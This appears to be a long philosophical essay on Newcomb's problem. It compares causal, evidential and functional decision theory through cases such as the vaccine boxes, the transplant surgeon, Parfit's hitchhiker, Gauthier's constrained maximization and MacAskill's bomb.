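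There is a little evidence that people are predictable enough for this. Neal describes a 1992 study in which Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program, very successful so far, had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. There was no program. Sixty-five per cent took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal warns that this is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people, and the stakes were only about a dollar.

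He argues that people facing a statistical predictor should take both boxes, and Sjölander's threshold supports him. If a woman in the larger group who has always been a two-boxer becomes a one-boxer, her chance of a million is still about 14 per cent, unless the switch somehow also changes which group she is in. Otherwise she loses a thousand dollars and gains nothing, so even an experiment that varies the decision theory favours two-boxing here.

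Neal thinks that the only way to build a nearly perfect predictor would be to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail. If a simulated person is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, then a participant can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Provided that she cares what the real participant gets, one-boxing is the better bet under CDT even if she thinks the probability that she is simulated is only about one in a thousand. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem, which is to take both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics and one box when it simulates the participant.

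That does not cover a predictor who scans people's brains and can tell fairly well how they make decisions, without simulating anyone. The participant then knows that she is not a simulation and that her act has no effect on what is in the box. But her way of deciding does affect the prediction, easily by more than one part in a thousand. A one-boxing procedure therefore makes her richer, while the act of two-boxing still gains her a thousand dollars, so Greene's two experiments still give opposite results.

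## Newcomb's problem when the prize is moral good

Replacing the dollars in Newcomb's problem with doses of vaccine does not change either side's calculation. But a moral prize may help two-boxers, because many moral philosophers already hold an account of what an agent ought to do which implies that she should take both boxes.

*Consequentialism* is the view that the value of outcomes is all that fundamentally matters in ethics. In its simplest form, act-consequentialism, the right act is the available act that would have the best consequences. Consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good. Some count only the well-being of people and animals, for example, while others also count undamaged ecosystems. The argument requires only that they have some ranking of outcomes.

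### Two senses of "ought"

Suppose that someone must choose one of three closed boxes. She knows that the middle box contains $9 and that one of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other nothing, but she doesn't know which. In fact the $10 is in the right-hand box.

Spencer (2019) uses this case in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* to separate two senses of "ought". In the *objective* sense, she ought to take the right-hand box, because that would have the best outcome. In the *subjective* sense, which depends on her beliefs, she ought to take the middle box, because $9 for certain is better than an even chance of $10. Decision theory is about the subjective sense, and nobody would call her irrational for missing the extra dollar.

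### Schwarz's morally perfect agent

Consequentialists define the objective "ought" by what *would* happen if the agent chose each act. In the blog post *One-boxing and objective consequentialism* (2018), Schwarz points out that nobody defines it by what *will* happen if she chooses it. The two can differ in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can agree that if she takes only the closed box, it will very probably be full, since the predictor is accurate, but she denies that taking only that box would make it full. The objective "ought" takes every fact into account, known or unknown, including what the closed box already contains. So in this sense consequentialists compare acts as causal decision theorists do, by what each act would bring about.

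Schwarz first considers an agent who knows exactly what each act would lead to. He finds no conflict with EDT here, because the evidential and causal calculations give the same result. He then turns to a Newcomb problem in which the boxes hold moral value and the agent wants exactly what consequentialists rank highest.

In the vaccine version, suppose the number of lives saved is all that matters morally and all she cares about. She doesn't know whether the closed box is full, but she knows taking both boxes would save a thousand more people either way. She therefore knows she objectively ought to two-box, even though two-boxing is irrational according to EDT.

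Schwarz admits this is not a contradiction, but he thinks a decision theory should not imply that a morally perfect agent is irrational for doing what she knows she morally ought to do. He extends the objection to every other theory on which she should take one box, including timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. He also extends it beyond consequentialism, since philosophers can restate almost any sensible moral theory as a ranking of outcomes.

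The three-box case gives one-boxers a partial answer. The woman who takes the middle box knows for certain that it is not the best one, yet it is rational for her to take it. So it can't always be irrational to do what one knows to be objectively wrong. But she can't tell which box is best, whereas the agent in Schwarz's case can. His argument depends on the principle that it is rational for people to do the objectively best act when they can identify it.

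Making the prize moral good instead of money also matters less than it seems to. A selfish agent facing the ordinary boxes knows just as well which act would leave her richer, so the same argument applies to her. But she may not care what she objectively ought to do, while an objective consequentialist defines right and wrong by it.

### Spencer and Wells's argument

Schwarz took his inspiration from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, who argue for two-boxing without relying on morality. In *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2017), Spencer and Wells define the *actual value* of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. Their argument has two premises:

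1. If an agent is stably in a position to know that one option has a higher actual value than all the others, then rationality requires her to choose it.
2. An agent in Newcomb's problem is stably in a position to know this about taking both boxes.

So rationality requires her to take both boxes. "Stably" means that she could still know which option is best, supposing she chooses it.

The reason for this condition is a case called the Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in box B if it expected her to take A, $100 in box A if it expected her to take B, and $50 in each if it expected her to take the envelope. If she is sure she will take A, she has good reason to think the $100 is in B. But once she settles on B, she loses that reason and has equally good reason to think the money is in A, so what she knows about the boxes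 can't guide her choice.

Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope. An agent who follows CDT never does, because the expected values she calculates for the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more.

Spencer and Wells also reject the usual argument for two-boxing, that one should never choose a dominated act. In another of their games, the agent presses one of two buttons and gets whatever is in the box connected to it. One box has $100 and the other is empty, and again the predictor tries to put the money in the box she won't get. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is right about 90 per cent of right-handed presses and only half of left-handed ones. People who use their right hand therefore average $15, compared with $50 for those who use their left. Spencer and Wells think it is irrational to use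 the right hand, even though doing so is better by $5 wherever the money is.

That sounds like what one-boxers say about Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells see two differences. Everyone in the button game chooses in a room containing the same $105, so people who use their right hand can't blame their poverty on worse opportunities, as two-boxers do. They also can never be confident both that they will press a certain button and that it is the better one, whereas a two-boxer can be confident that she will take both boxes and that this is the better act. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* builds a hybrid of Newcomb's problem and the Frustrater to show how hard it is to defend both two-boxing and taking the envelope.

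### Can one-boxers reject the first premise?

The second premise is hard to deny in Nozick's story, so one-boxers have to deny the first. Spencer and Wells think the only plausible way to deny it is to say that the objectively best act is something other than the one with the highest actual value. Arif Ahmed, a committed one-boxer, suggested to them that we could find the objectively best act by setting aside every fact that the agent's choice would be evidence about, then calculating each option's expected value from the remaining facts. In Newcomb's problem we would set aside what is in the closed box, so one-boxing would count as objectively best.

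Spencer and Wells reply with the Frustrater. Suppose that the $100 is in box A. Surely the agent objectively ought to take box A, but on Ahmed's proposal she objectively ought to take the envelope. This reply is strong because the objective "ought" was supposed to depend on all the facts, and the proposal leaves out the most important one, which is where the money is.

One could also resist by questioning whether it is always rational to choose the option one knows is best. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, calls it a platitude that people may always knowingly choose their best option. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, replies that even causal decision theorists have to reject that claim.

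In Gallow's example, Casey must choose between two envelopes and is certain that his fairy godmother correctly predicted which he would take. She put money only in the envelope she predicted, $1 if it was the first and a much larger sum, say $100, if it was the second. Casey is 99 per cent confident that he will take the first envelope. Suppose that this is enough for him to know that he will. Then he also knows that only the first envelope contains money. But its expected value under CDT is 0.99 × $1 = $0.99, while the second envelope's is 0.01 × $100 = $1. So under CDT he should take the second envelope, which he knows is empty.

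Gallow compares this to buying insurance, which can be sensible even for someone who knows she won't need it. She can know this and still have a small chance of being wrong, and a small chance of something very valuable can outweigh what she knows. Spencer would answer that Casey doesn't know which envelope is better, because the expected value of the other one is higher.

The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist should take one box if she thinks there is more than a one in a thousand chance that her choice determines what is in the box. Suppose she knows, in the everyday sense, that it doesn't, but still gives a probability of 0.002 that it does. In the vaccine version, one-boxing then saves 999,000 × 0.002 − 1,000 × 0.998 = 1,000 more people on average. So knowing in the everyday sense that two-boxing is better is not enough to make it rational.

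Certainty is a safer basis for the argument. In *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, Ahmed and Spencer (2019) argue that EDT is incompatible with the principle that, if options have objective values, it is always rational to choose an option that one is *certain* has the highest. They think the argument from Newcomb's problem fails to show this, but that a different argument succeeds. In response, one of them is inclined to reject EDT and the other to deny that options have objective values at all.

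Some philosophers have independent doubts about objective values. Consequentialists compare what an act leads to with what its alternatives would have led to, and Alan Hájek calls the foundations of objective consequentialism "highly dubious" in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. These doubts are strongest when there may be no fact about what an untaken act would have led to, and weaker in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the closed box are already fixed.

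### Assessing procedures by their results

So far, consequentialism has supported only two-boxing. But consequentialists can also judge rules, motives and decision procedures by their results, and the one-boxer's decision procedure has excellent results.

This idea grew out of the objection that consequentialism defeats itself, because people who tried to calculate the consequences of everything they did would do less good. Greaves (2016), in *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*, describes several ways this can happen. Someone who sees a child drowning has no time for long calculations. Someone who has promised to phone a tiresome aunt, and then gets invited to a party, will be tempted to underestimate how much the aunt would mind a missed call. A person who visits a sick friend only after checking that nothing else would do more good may become estranged from her friends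 and from her own feelings about them.

R. Eugene Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered such objections by separating an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. (Utilitarianism is the kind of consequentialism that ranks outcomes by well-being.) This is the moral counterpart of separating a criterion of rationality from a decision procedure. The example of the calculating friend shows that consequentialist calculation can be a bad procedure, but not that the account of rightness is false. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, explains that on this view consequentialists should decide in whichever way leads to the best outcome.

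Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, applied the idea to a person's character. In one example, Juan spends money on an extra trip to see his wife, who is feeling low, although the money might have done more good if given to charity. A consequentialist can say that the trip was the wrong act but that Juan should still be the kind of husband who makes it. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, take Railton to hold that the consequentialist standard governs such a person's relationships without being his motive in them. They think this still leaves him alienated from his friends, because the problem doesn't lie only in his motives.

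The agent in the vaccine case is in a similar position to Juan. She does far more good by being a one-boxer, if her way of deciding affects the prediction, but taking both boxes still has better results than taking one. On Bales's and Railton's approach, she should be a one-boxer, but it is wrong for her to one-box.

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defended a more ambitious view, *global consequentialism*, in 2000. On the purest version, as Elliott Thornley describes it, everything, including climates and eye colours, is right or wrong according to its consequences. Greaves's formula also specifies the role the thing plays. The right thing to have in a given role is the one that would have better consequences in that role than any alternative. The role matters because, for instance, the best act to *try* to perform may not be the best act to perform.

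In Newcomb's problem, the formula implies that the right decision procedure to have before the prediction is the one-boxer's, but that the right act afterwards is to take both boxes. Greaves asks what someone should do when the right act differs from the one the right procedure would select, and leaves the question open. In a later chapter, *Global consequentialism* (2020), she defends the view against the charge of inconsistency, but doubts that it adds much to simply assessing how good various things are.

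That doubt seems justified here. Calling the one-boxer's disposition "right" means only that it has good results. It doesn't help the agent decide which boxes to take. McElwee (2019), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, argues that such verdicts are most plausible as claims about reasons for action. On this reading, the agent has a strong reason to *become* a one-boxer before the predictor makes its prediction, and causal decision theorists already accept that.

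A consequentialist needs a further principle to get from the good disposition to the right act, and rule-consequentialists have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, they choose rules solely by how good their consequences are, then hold that these rules determine which acts are wrong. If people's acceptance of a one-boxing rule would lead the predictor to fill more boxes, two-boxing could be wrong even though the act itself does more good. But Greaves points out that the step from rules to acts is not itself consequentialist. It resembles Gauthier's step from rational dispositions to rational acts, and a two-boxer can reject it for the same reason.

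### The transplant surgeon

One-boxers can also try to show that CDT leads people with good values to do terrible things. In *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, orthonormal argues that people often blame consequentialist values for problems that a decision theory causes.

The post discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's well-known example of a surgeon with five patients who will each die without a transplant of a different organ. A healthy traveller who comes in for a check-up is a match for all five. If he disappeared, nobody would suspect the surgeon. Should she kill him for his organs?

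Orthonormal assumes that the surgeon cares about everybody's welfare. If word might get out, she has an obvious reason not to kill one person to save five, since frightened people would stay away from hospitals and their health would suffer. But if she is sure she can keep the killing secret, it causes no such fear, and CDT favours it. A surgeon with the same values who follows TDT refuses. She reasons that if TDT recommended the killing, anyone at least as clever as she is could work that out, and would know that they were in danger in any hospital run by people who follow TDT.

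This case has nearly the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The patients are the predictor, their trust is the large prize, and the four extra lives are the small one. Suppose, for illustration, that if patients deduced that surgeons like her would kill, 1,000 people would die from avoiding hospitals for each such opportunity. Killing in secret is then the worse policy if it raises the chance that patients deduce this by more than 4 in 1,000. A surgeon who follows CDT ignores this chance, because her act on this occasion doesn't affect what anybody believes.

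How well the argument works therefore depends on how well patients can predict surgeons. One commenter objected that we can stipulate that nobody will suspect the surgeon of following TDT either. Orthonormal replied that the surgeon would need an enormous advantage over everybody else for the idea never to occur to them. Another commenter guessed that far fewer than one person in a thousand has heard of the relevant concepts, and was told that patients only need to ask themselves how trustworthy doctors are.

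Patients surely do ask that, but they mostly judge doctors by the profession's reputation, much as Neal's statistical predictor judges people by their group. If one surgeon changes how she decides, patients' estimate stays the same. TDT gives her a reason not to kill only if her reasoning is linked to what patients believe, and the fact that they think about doctors doesn't establish that link.

Commenters also asked which decisions count as the same decision. A surgeon might resolve to kill only when the victim has some unique feature, such as a particular red baseball cap and $1.94 in his left pocket. One reply was that two situations count as the same if the differences between them don't greatly affect what is at stake. The commenter who raised the problem found this somewhat circular, because we would already need to know how similar two situations must be for similar decisions to have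 similar results.

A causal decision theorist can also explain why a good surgeon wouldn't kill the traveller. If patients can judge a doctor's character at all, medical schools do more good by training doctors who never consider killing a patient. This is Railton's approach again, and it has the same drawback, because the causal decision theorist would have to say that the secret killing would be the right act if it did save more lives, and that good surgeons are people who wouldn't do it.

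A commenter called Yvain proposed a version in which the killing is public. The government passes a law allowing the police to kill anyone whose organs could save at least five patients, and the police find suitable people through genetic records. Because the policy is public, nobody has to deduce it. People's reactions are ordinary effects of passing the law, so a legislator who follows CDT and one who follows TDT would weigh the same effects and reach the same decision.

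Many commenters thought these harms would be severe. People would avoid genetic tests, neglect their health or deliberately damage their organs, and the government would gain a frightening power over its citizens. These are good reasons to oppose the law, but they depend on the facts, and another commenter tried to remove some of these objections by having an incorruptible and infallible machine do the killing. Someone else said that people would feel endangered only because they are bad at judging small risks, and that he would vote for the law if they weren't.

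One of orthonormal's replies was that people deeply value autonomy, which one reader thought came much closer to the real objection. But this is an objection about values. If autonomy matters in itself, the law may be wrong even if it saves lives overall, whichever decision theory a legislator follows. If only the number of lives matters and the law saves more, both theories favour it. So orthonormal has shown at most that CDT is to blame in the secret case. Even there, TDT gives the surgeon an odd reason to spare the traveller, which is that other people would stop going to hospital, whereas most people would say the reason is what killing him would do to him.

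### Does "consequentialist" favour either choice?

If the word describes only what someone wants, it favours neither choice. A person who wants to do as much good as possible can follow CDT, EDT or FDT, just as the surgeon could. If the word describes the usual theory of right acts, it favours two-boxing, because that theory compares what each act would cause, given that the closed box is already full or empty.

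A defender of FDT might want to redefine the consequences of an act to include whatever would be different if the agent's decision procedure returned a different act. One-boxing would then normally count as saving a million people. But a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time leaves the box empty for one in ten one-boxers. If one-boxing is always the objectively right act, it is right for those people too, although they save nobody and could have saved a thousand by taking both boxes. A consequentialist who takes one box does better to admit that two-boxing would have done more good and argue that one-boxing was still the rational choice.

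## Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who leaves the thousand dollars behind can still hope to find a million in the closed box. In Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes problem, she already knows what she has gained when she chooses, so giving up money can't be evidence that she has gained more.

One case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Yudkowsky and Soares add figures to it. An agent is stranded in the desert and will die there without help. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and give it to him. He will have no way of making her pay, but he can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether people are lying, and he leaves behind anyone he thinks is lying. The question is whether she should pay once she has reached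 the city.

CDT favours keeping the money, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. EDT favours keeping it too, because the agent already knows that she is safe, and learning that she had paid would only tell her that she was $1,000 poorer. But an agent who follows either theory can work this out in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves her to die. If he is equally accurate about everybody, then on average people who would pay lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while people who wouldn't pay lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

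The other problem is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Greene notes that Gibbard and Harper discussed a similar problem, in which the agent takes the contents of the closed box, sees what they are, and then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand dollars behind *on seeing that both boxes are full*. An agent who sees two full boxes can have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. According to both CDT and EDT, the agent should take the larger sum. The predictor therefore nearly always leaves the second box empty for people who follow those theories, and they get $1,000.

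Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent, with the lift in place of the million. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, perhaps because cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved their life. An agent who cares about that has a reason to pay on any theory, so a test of the theories has to leave such feelings out. The agent can still be unselfish. She could be a doctor who wants only to save as many lives as she can, would spend the $1,000 on medicine, and knows that the driver would gamble it away. She will save far more people if she is someone who would pay, but once she reaches the city, she will save more by not paying.

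### How FDT works

An agent who follows FDT pays. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 when people enter 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both compute the same function, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the calculators' behaviour *subjunctively depends* on it. Like the second calculator, a good predictor works out what the agent's function returns in a given situation, so if the function returned something else, the prediction would be different too.

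One illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who follows CDT treats the twin's choice as fixed and defects, and so does the twin. An agent who follows FDT considers what would happen if her reasoning led her to cooperate, and what would happen if it led her to defect. Either way, the twin would reach the same conclusion as she does, so she cooperates and both get $1,000,000.

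On all three theories, the agent chooses the act *a* with the highest expected utility, but each theory has its own way of calculating it:

- EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P gives her probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The *do* operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, changes whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else alone. CDT applies it to the agent's physical act, while FDT applies it to the output of her decision function, so accurate predictions of that output change too.

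The observation x also plays a different part. In the first two formulas, the agent takes x as given and ignores every possibility in which she would have seen something else. In the third, x only picks out which output she is setting, namely her response to seeing x. That is why an agent who follows FDT leaves the thousand dollars even when she can see the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, she reasons as follows:

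1. I see a full box, so I am choosing what my procedure returns when it sees a full box.
2. Suppose it returns "one box". There is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box, so I get $1,000,000. There is a 1 per cent chance that she made a mistake and left it empty, in which case I take the $1,000. The expected payoff is $990,010.
3. Suppose it returns "both boxes". There is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw this, so I find an empty box and get $1,000. There is a 1 per cent chance that she made a mistake and I get $1,001,000. The expected payoff is $11,000.
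4. The first is higher, so I take one box.

In the third step, the agent supposes that the box in front of her is probably empty, although she can see a million dollars in it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this is strange, but they give three arguments for it. First, agents who follow CDT or EDT would bind themselves to leave the thousand dollars if they heard about the game in advance, and if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to act as if one had. Second, a rational agent should never pay to avoid information, yet an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold. The blindfold would turn the game into the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she would take one box and could expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. Third, agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first two arguments get their force from the third.

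FDT doesn't always favour giving something up. In another of their cases, an agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor then writes to ask for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Paying would be good news about the house, so an agent who follows EDT pays. But being someone who pays has no effect on termites, so agents who follow CDT or FDT refuse.

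### From a good disposition to a rational act

The third argument assumes that if a procedure is the best one to have, the acts it selects are rational, a step Gauthier spent years defending. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers, which is like the hitchhiker's case without the unusual driver. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both will do better if they harvest together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he will gain nothing by helping. His neighbour knows this and is a good judge of sincerity. Unless the first farmer can sincerely promise to return the help, they will both harvest alone.

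To make a sincere promise, one has to intend to keep it, and Gauthier thinks that a rational person can't intend to do what he expects to have sufficient reason not to do. If the farmer always chooses the act that will make his life go best from then on, he can't make the promise, and his life goes worse. Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if and only if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the effects of the acts it makes possible, such as the promise, as well as the effects of the acts it selects. On this view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, so the farmer should help his neighbour and the hitchhiker should pay.

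Gauthier says that his argument does not require the agent's concerns to be about himself. The agent could aim for the world to go as well as possible from his own perspective. But the argument does require people to disagree about which outcome is best, because otherwise they would not need such promises.

In his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier called the resulting theory *constrained maximization*. Darwall (1986) describes it as the view that a person should keep mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and maximise his own utility everywhere else. Darwall points out that Gauthier thinks this is the correct theory of rational conduct, not just a useful one to believe.

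McClennen and Meacham reach similar conclusions in other ways. Greene quotes McClennen's hope of showing that rationality is "a positive capacity, not a liability". McClennen's advice to keep one's resolutions works for the hitchhiker, who can resolve to pay while she is in the desert, but not for someone who comes across two full boxes without warning. Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory covers both cases because, under it, the agent acts as she would have bound herself to act if she could have.

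### Parfit on rational irrationality

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and in that state he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber sees that threats are now useless and leaves. Taking the drug was rational, since it probably saved the children. On Gauthier's view, burning the manuscripts is rational too, because it results from the best disposition to have.

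Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. Parfit therefore adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. He remarks that even Hume required a rational agent to try to achieve his aims.

Parfit also asks *when* a disposition has to be good for the agent. He distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's view, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if

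- (A) one acquired it because one reasonably believed it would make one's life go better;
- (B) one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better; or
- (C) one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.

In one thought experiment, two men on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other obeys him. To stay free, the second man makes himself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

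Under (A), it is rational to refuse and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, but later moved to (B), under which the victim may hand over the coconut because the disposition has turned out badly. Parfit therefore adds to the case that the same disposition had once saved the victim's life. The disposition has then been good for him on the whole, so under (B), as under (A), he should die rather than hand over the coconut.

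Version (C) avoids this result, but under (C) the hitchhiker should keep the money, because being someone who pays does her no further good once she is in the city. Gauthier needs (A) or (B) to conclude that she should pay, and both can require people to die over a coconut.

Parfit also doubts that a theory's good effects could show that it is true. Gauthier started from the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. He argued that, on this theory, it is rational to switch to his own. Shelly Kagan objected that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two conflict, and if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. Gauthier later argued for his view directly, but Parfit thinks the benefits of believing a theory still don't show that it is true. If a demon rewarded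 people for believing that rational agents must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, the belief would be well worth having but still false.

Gauthier answers that acts differ from beliefs. A belief is true or false however one arrived at it, but he sees no similar standard for judging a single act independently of good deliberation. He admits that his opponent's position is consistent, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim, which is a mistake if another account avoids this.

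Gauthier and Parfit both think the hitchhiker should become someone who pays, if she can. They disagree only about whether she is rational when she hands over the money. This disagreement matters in practice because Gauthier thinks people may be unable to intend an act they believe will be irrational. Parfit replies that they could sometimes still acquire the disposition to act that way, using drugs or hypnosis if necessary.

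FDT avoids part of Parfit's criticism. Parfit regards the acts that result from a good disposition as its unwelcome side effects. This is plainly right about burning the manuscripts, since the robber was responding to the drug. But the driver is responding to a forecast of the payment itself. If the hitchhiker's procedure did not select paying, the driver would not have forecast it. So a defender of FDT can say that the man is irrational to burn his manuscripts and the hitchhiker is rational to pay.

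### The bomb

Unlike the hitchhiker, who has gained her life by the time she pays, the agent in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) has gained nothing. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor simulated her to forecast her choice, and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

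Under FDT, she should take the box with the bomb. If her procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there, and she would have saved $100. A mistake is so unlikely that FDT favours the left box unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks this breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

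Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, defended FDT in the comments. The story implies that the odds are a trillion trillion to one against someone who would take the left box ever seeing a bomb. Demski compares the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at those odds, loses, and complains that it no longer looks like a good bet. He thinks a description of a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over everything that might have happened.

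The comparison is incomplete because a gambler who has lost has no choice left. The agent in front of the bomb is more like a gambler who is told he may take his stake back. Demski could answer that nobody would accept bets from someone who took back every losing stake. That is a good reason to be someone who pays his debts, but Parfit would still deny that it makes each payment rational.

Gauthier's later view divides these cases in an appealing way. As MacIntosh (2013) summarises it, a rational agent abandons a plan once she expects that carrying it out will leave her worse off than if she had never made it. By this test the hitchhiker should pay, because the driver was right about her and she would otherwise have died in the desert. The agent with two full boxes should leave the thousand dollars, because she would otherwise not have found the million. But the predictor was wrong about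 the agent with the bomb, and she should take the right-hand box. If she had always been someone who would do so, she would have lost $100 instead of her life.

The argument over FDT resumed on LessWrong in the summer of 2026. Defenders again pointed out how much the bomb case resembles the hitchhiker's debt, and one critic offered an example in which the predictor is right. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and the predictor wakes only the people she expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. Someone who has had thirty good years because of this disposition is better off for having it, so Gauthier's later test and FDT both imply that she should now cut off her leg. Most people would find this absurd, yet it differs from paying the driver only in that the loss is greater and comes later.

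MacAskill's story also doesn't specify what the simulation sees, which bears on whether such theories really are independent of desires. Wei Dai, who proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), raises this in the comments on MacAskill's critique. Under UDT, a close relative of FDT, an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities she had before observing anything. If the simulation sees no bomb, it will obviously take the left box, so a real bomb means that the predictor has made her one mistake. In that case, UDT also favours the right-hand box.

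If the simulation does see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she cares only about what happens to *her*. If she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her, because the simulation will end as soon as she makes it. If she is real, the left box will kill her. So she should take the right box. Dai says that UDT can't give that answer, because it applies only to desires about how the whole world goes, regardless of which person in it one is. It forces the agent to be altruistic towards her copies.

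Dai thinks humans plausibly have selfish desires of this kind, and he presumes that his point also applies to FDT. If he is right, these theories are less neutral about ends than CDT. A commenter replied that even a selfish person would bind herself, before opening her eyes, to take the left box. Dai agreed, but said she could still point out that she hadn't actually done so, and he wasn't sure how to answer her.

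### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms, including one about blackmail, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless the agent pays $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Agents who follow CDT or EDT pay, so they attract blackmail. Under FDT, the agent should refuse if the blackmailer is accurate enough. If she wrongly threatens 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse, they lose an average of $900, which is better than losing $1,000 every time. If her error rate is above 0.1 per cent, the agent should pay.

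Schwarz lowers the price to $1. He thinks someone facing ruin should obviously pay a dollar to escape it, but FDT can imply that she should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz considers this irrelevant, since she has already received one. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

A LessWrong user called dxu replied that the person reading the threat might be a hypothetical version of the agent, whose response the blackmailer is working out in advance. That version's response helps determine whether the real agent ever receives a threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. dxu's reply has some force if the blackmailer simulates people in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious, but none if the blackmailer only judges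 their characters.

Schwarz gives a case about having children. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT favoured having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So under FDT he should have a child. A man who follows CDT reasons that he already exists, so he stays childless and has a much better life.

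A commenter objected that if every ancestor had faced this choice and decided exactly the same way, the story could never have started. Schwarz replied that he meant the connection with the father to be imperfect, and that he saw no statistical sense in which people who follow FDT do better here. However, they might do better on average if we take the peculiar step of also counting men who never came into existence, since fewer followers of FDT would exist if it favoured childlessness. If we average only over men who exist, the followers of CDT do better.

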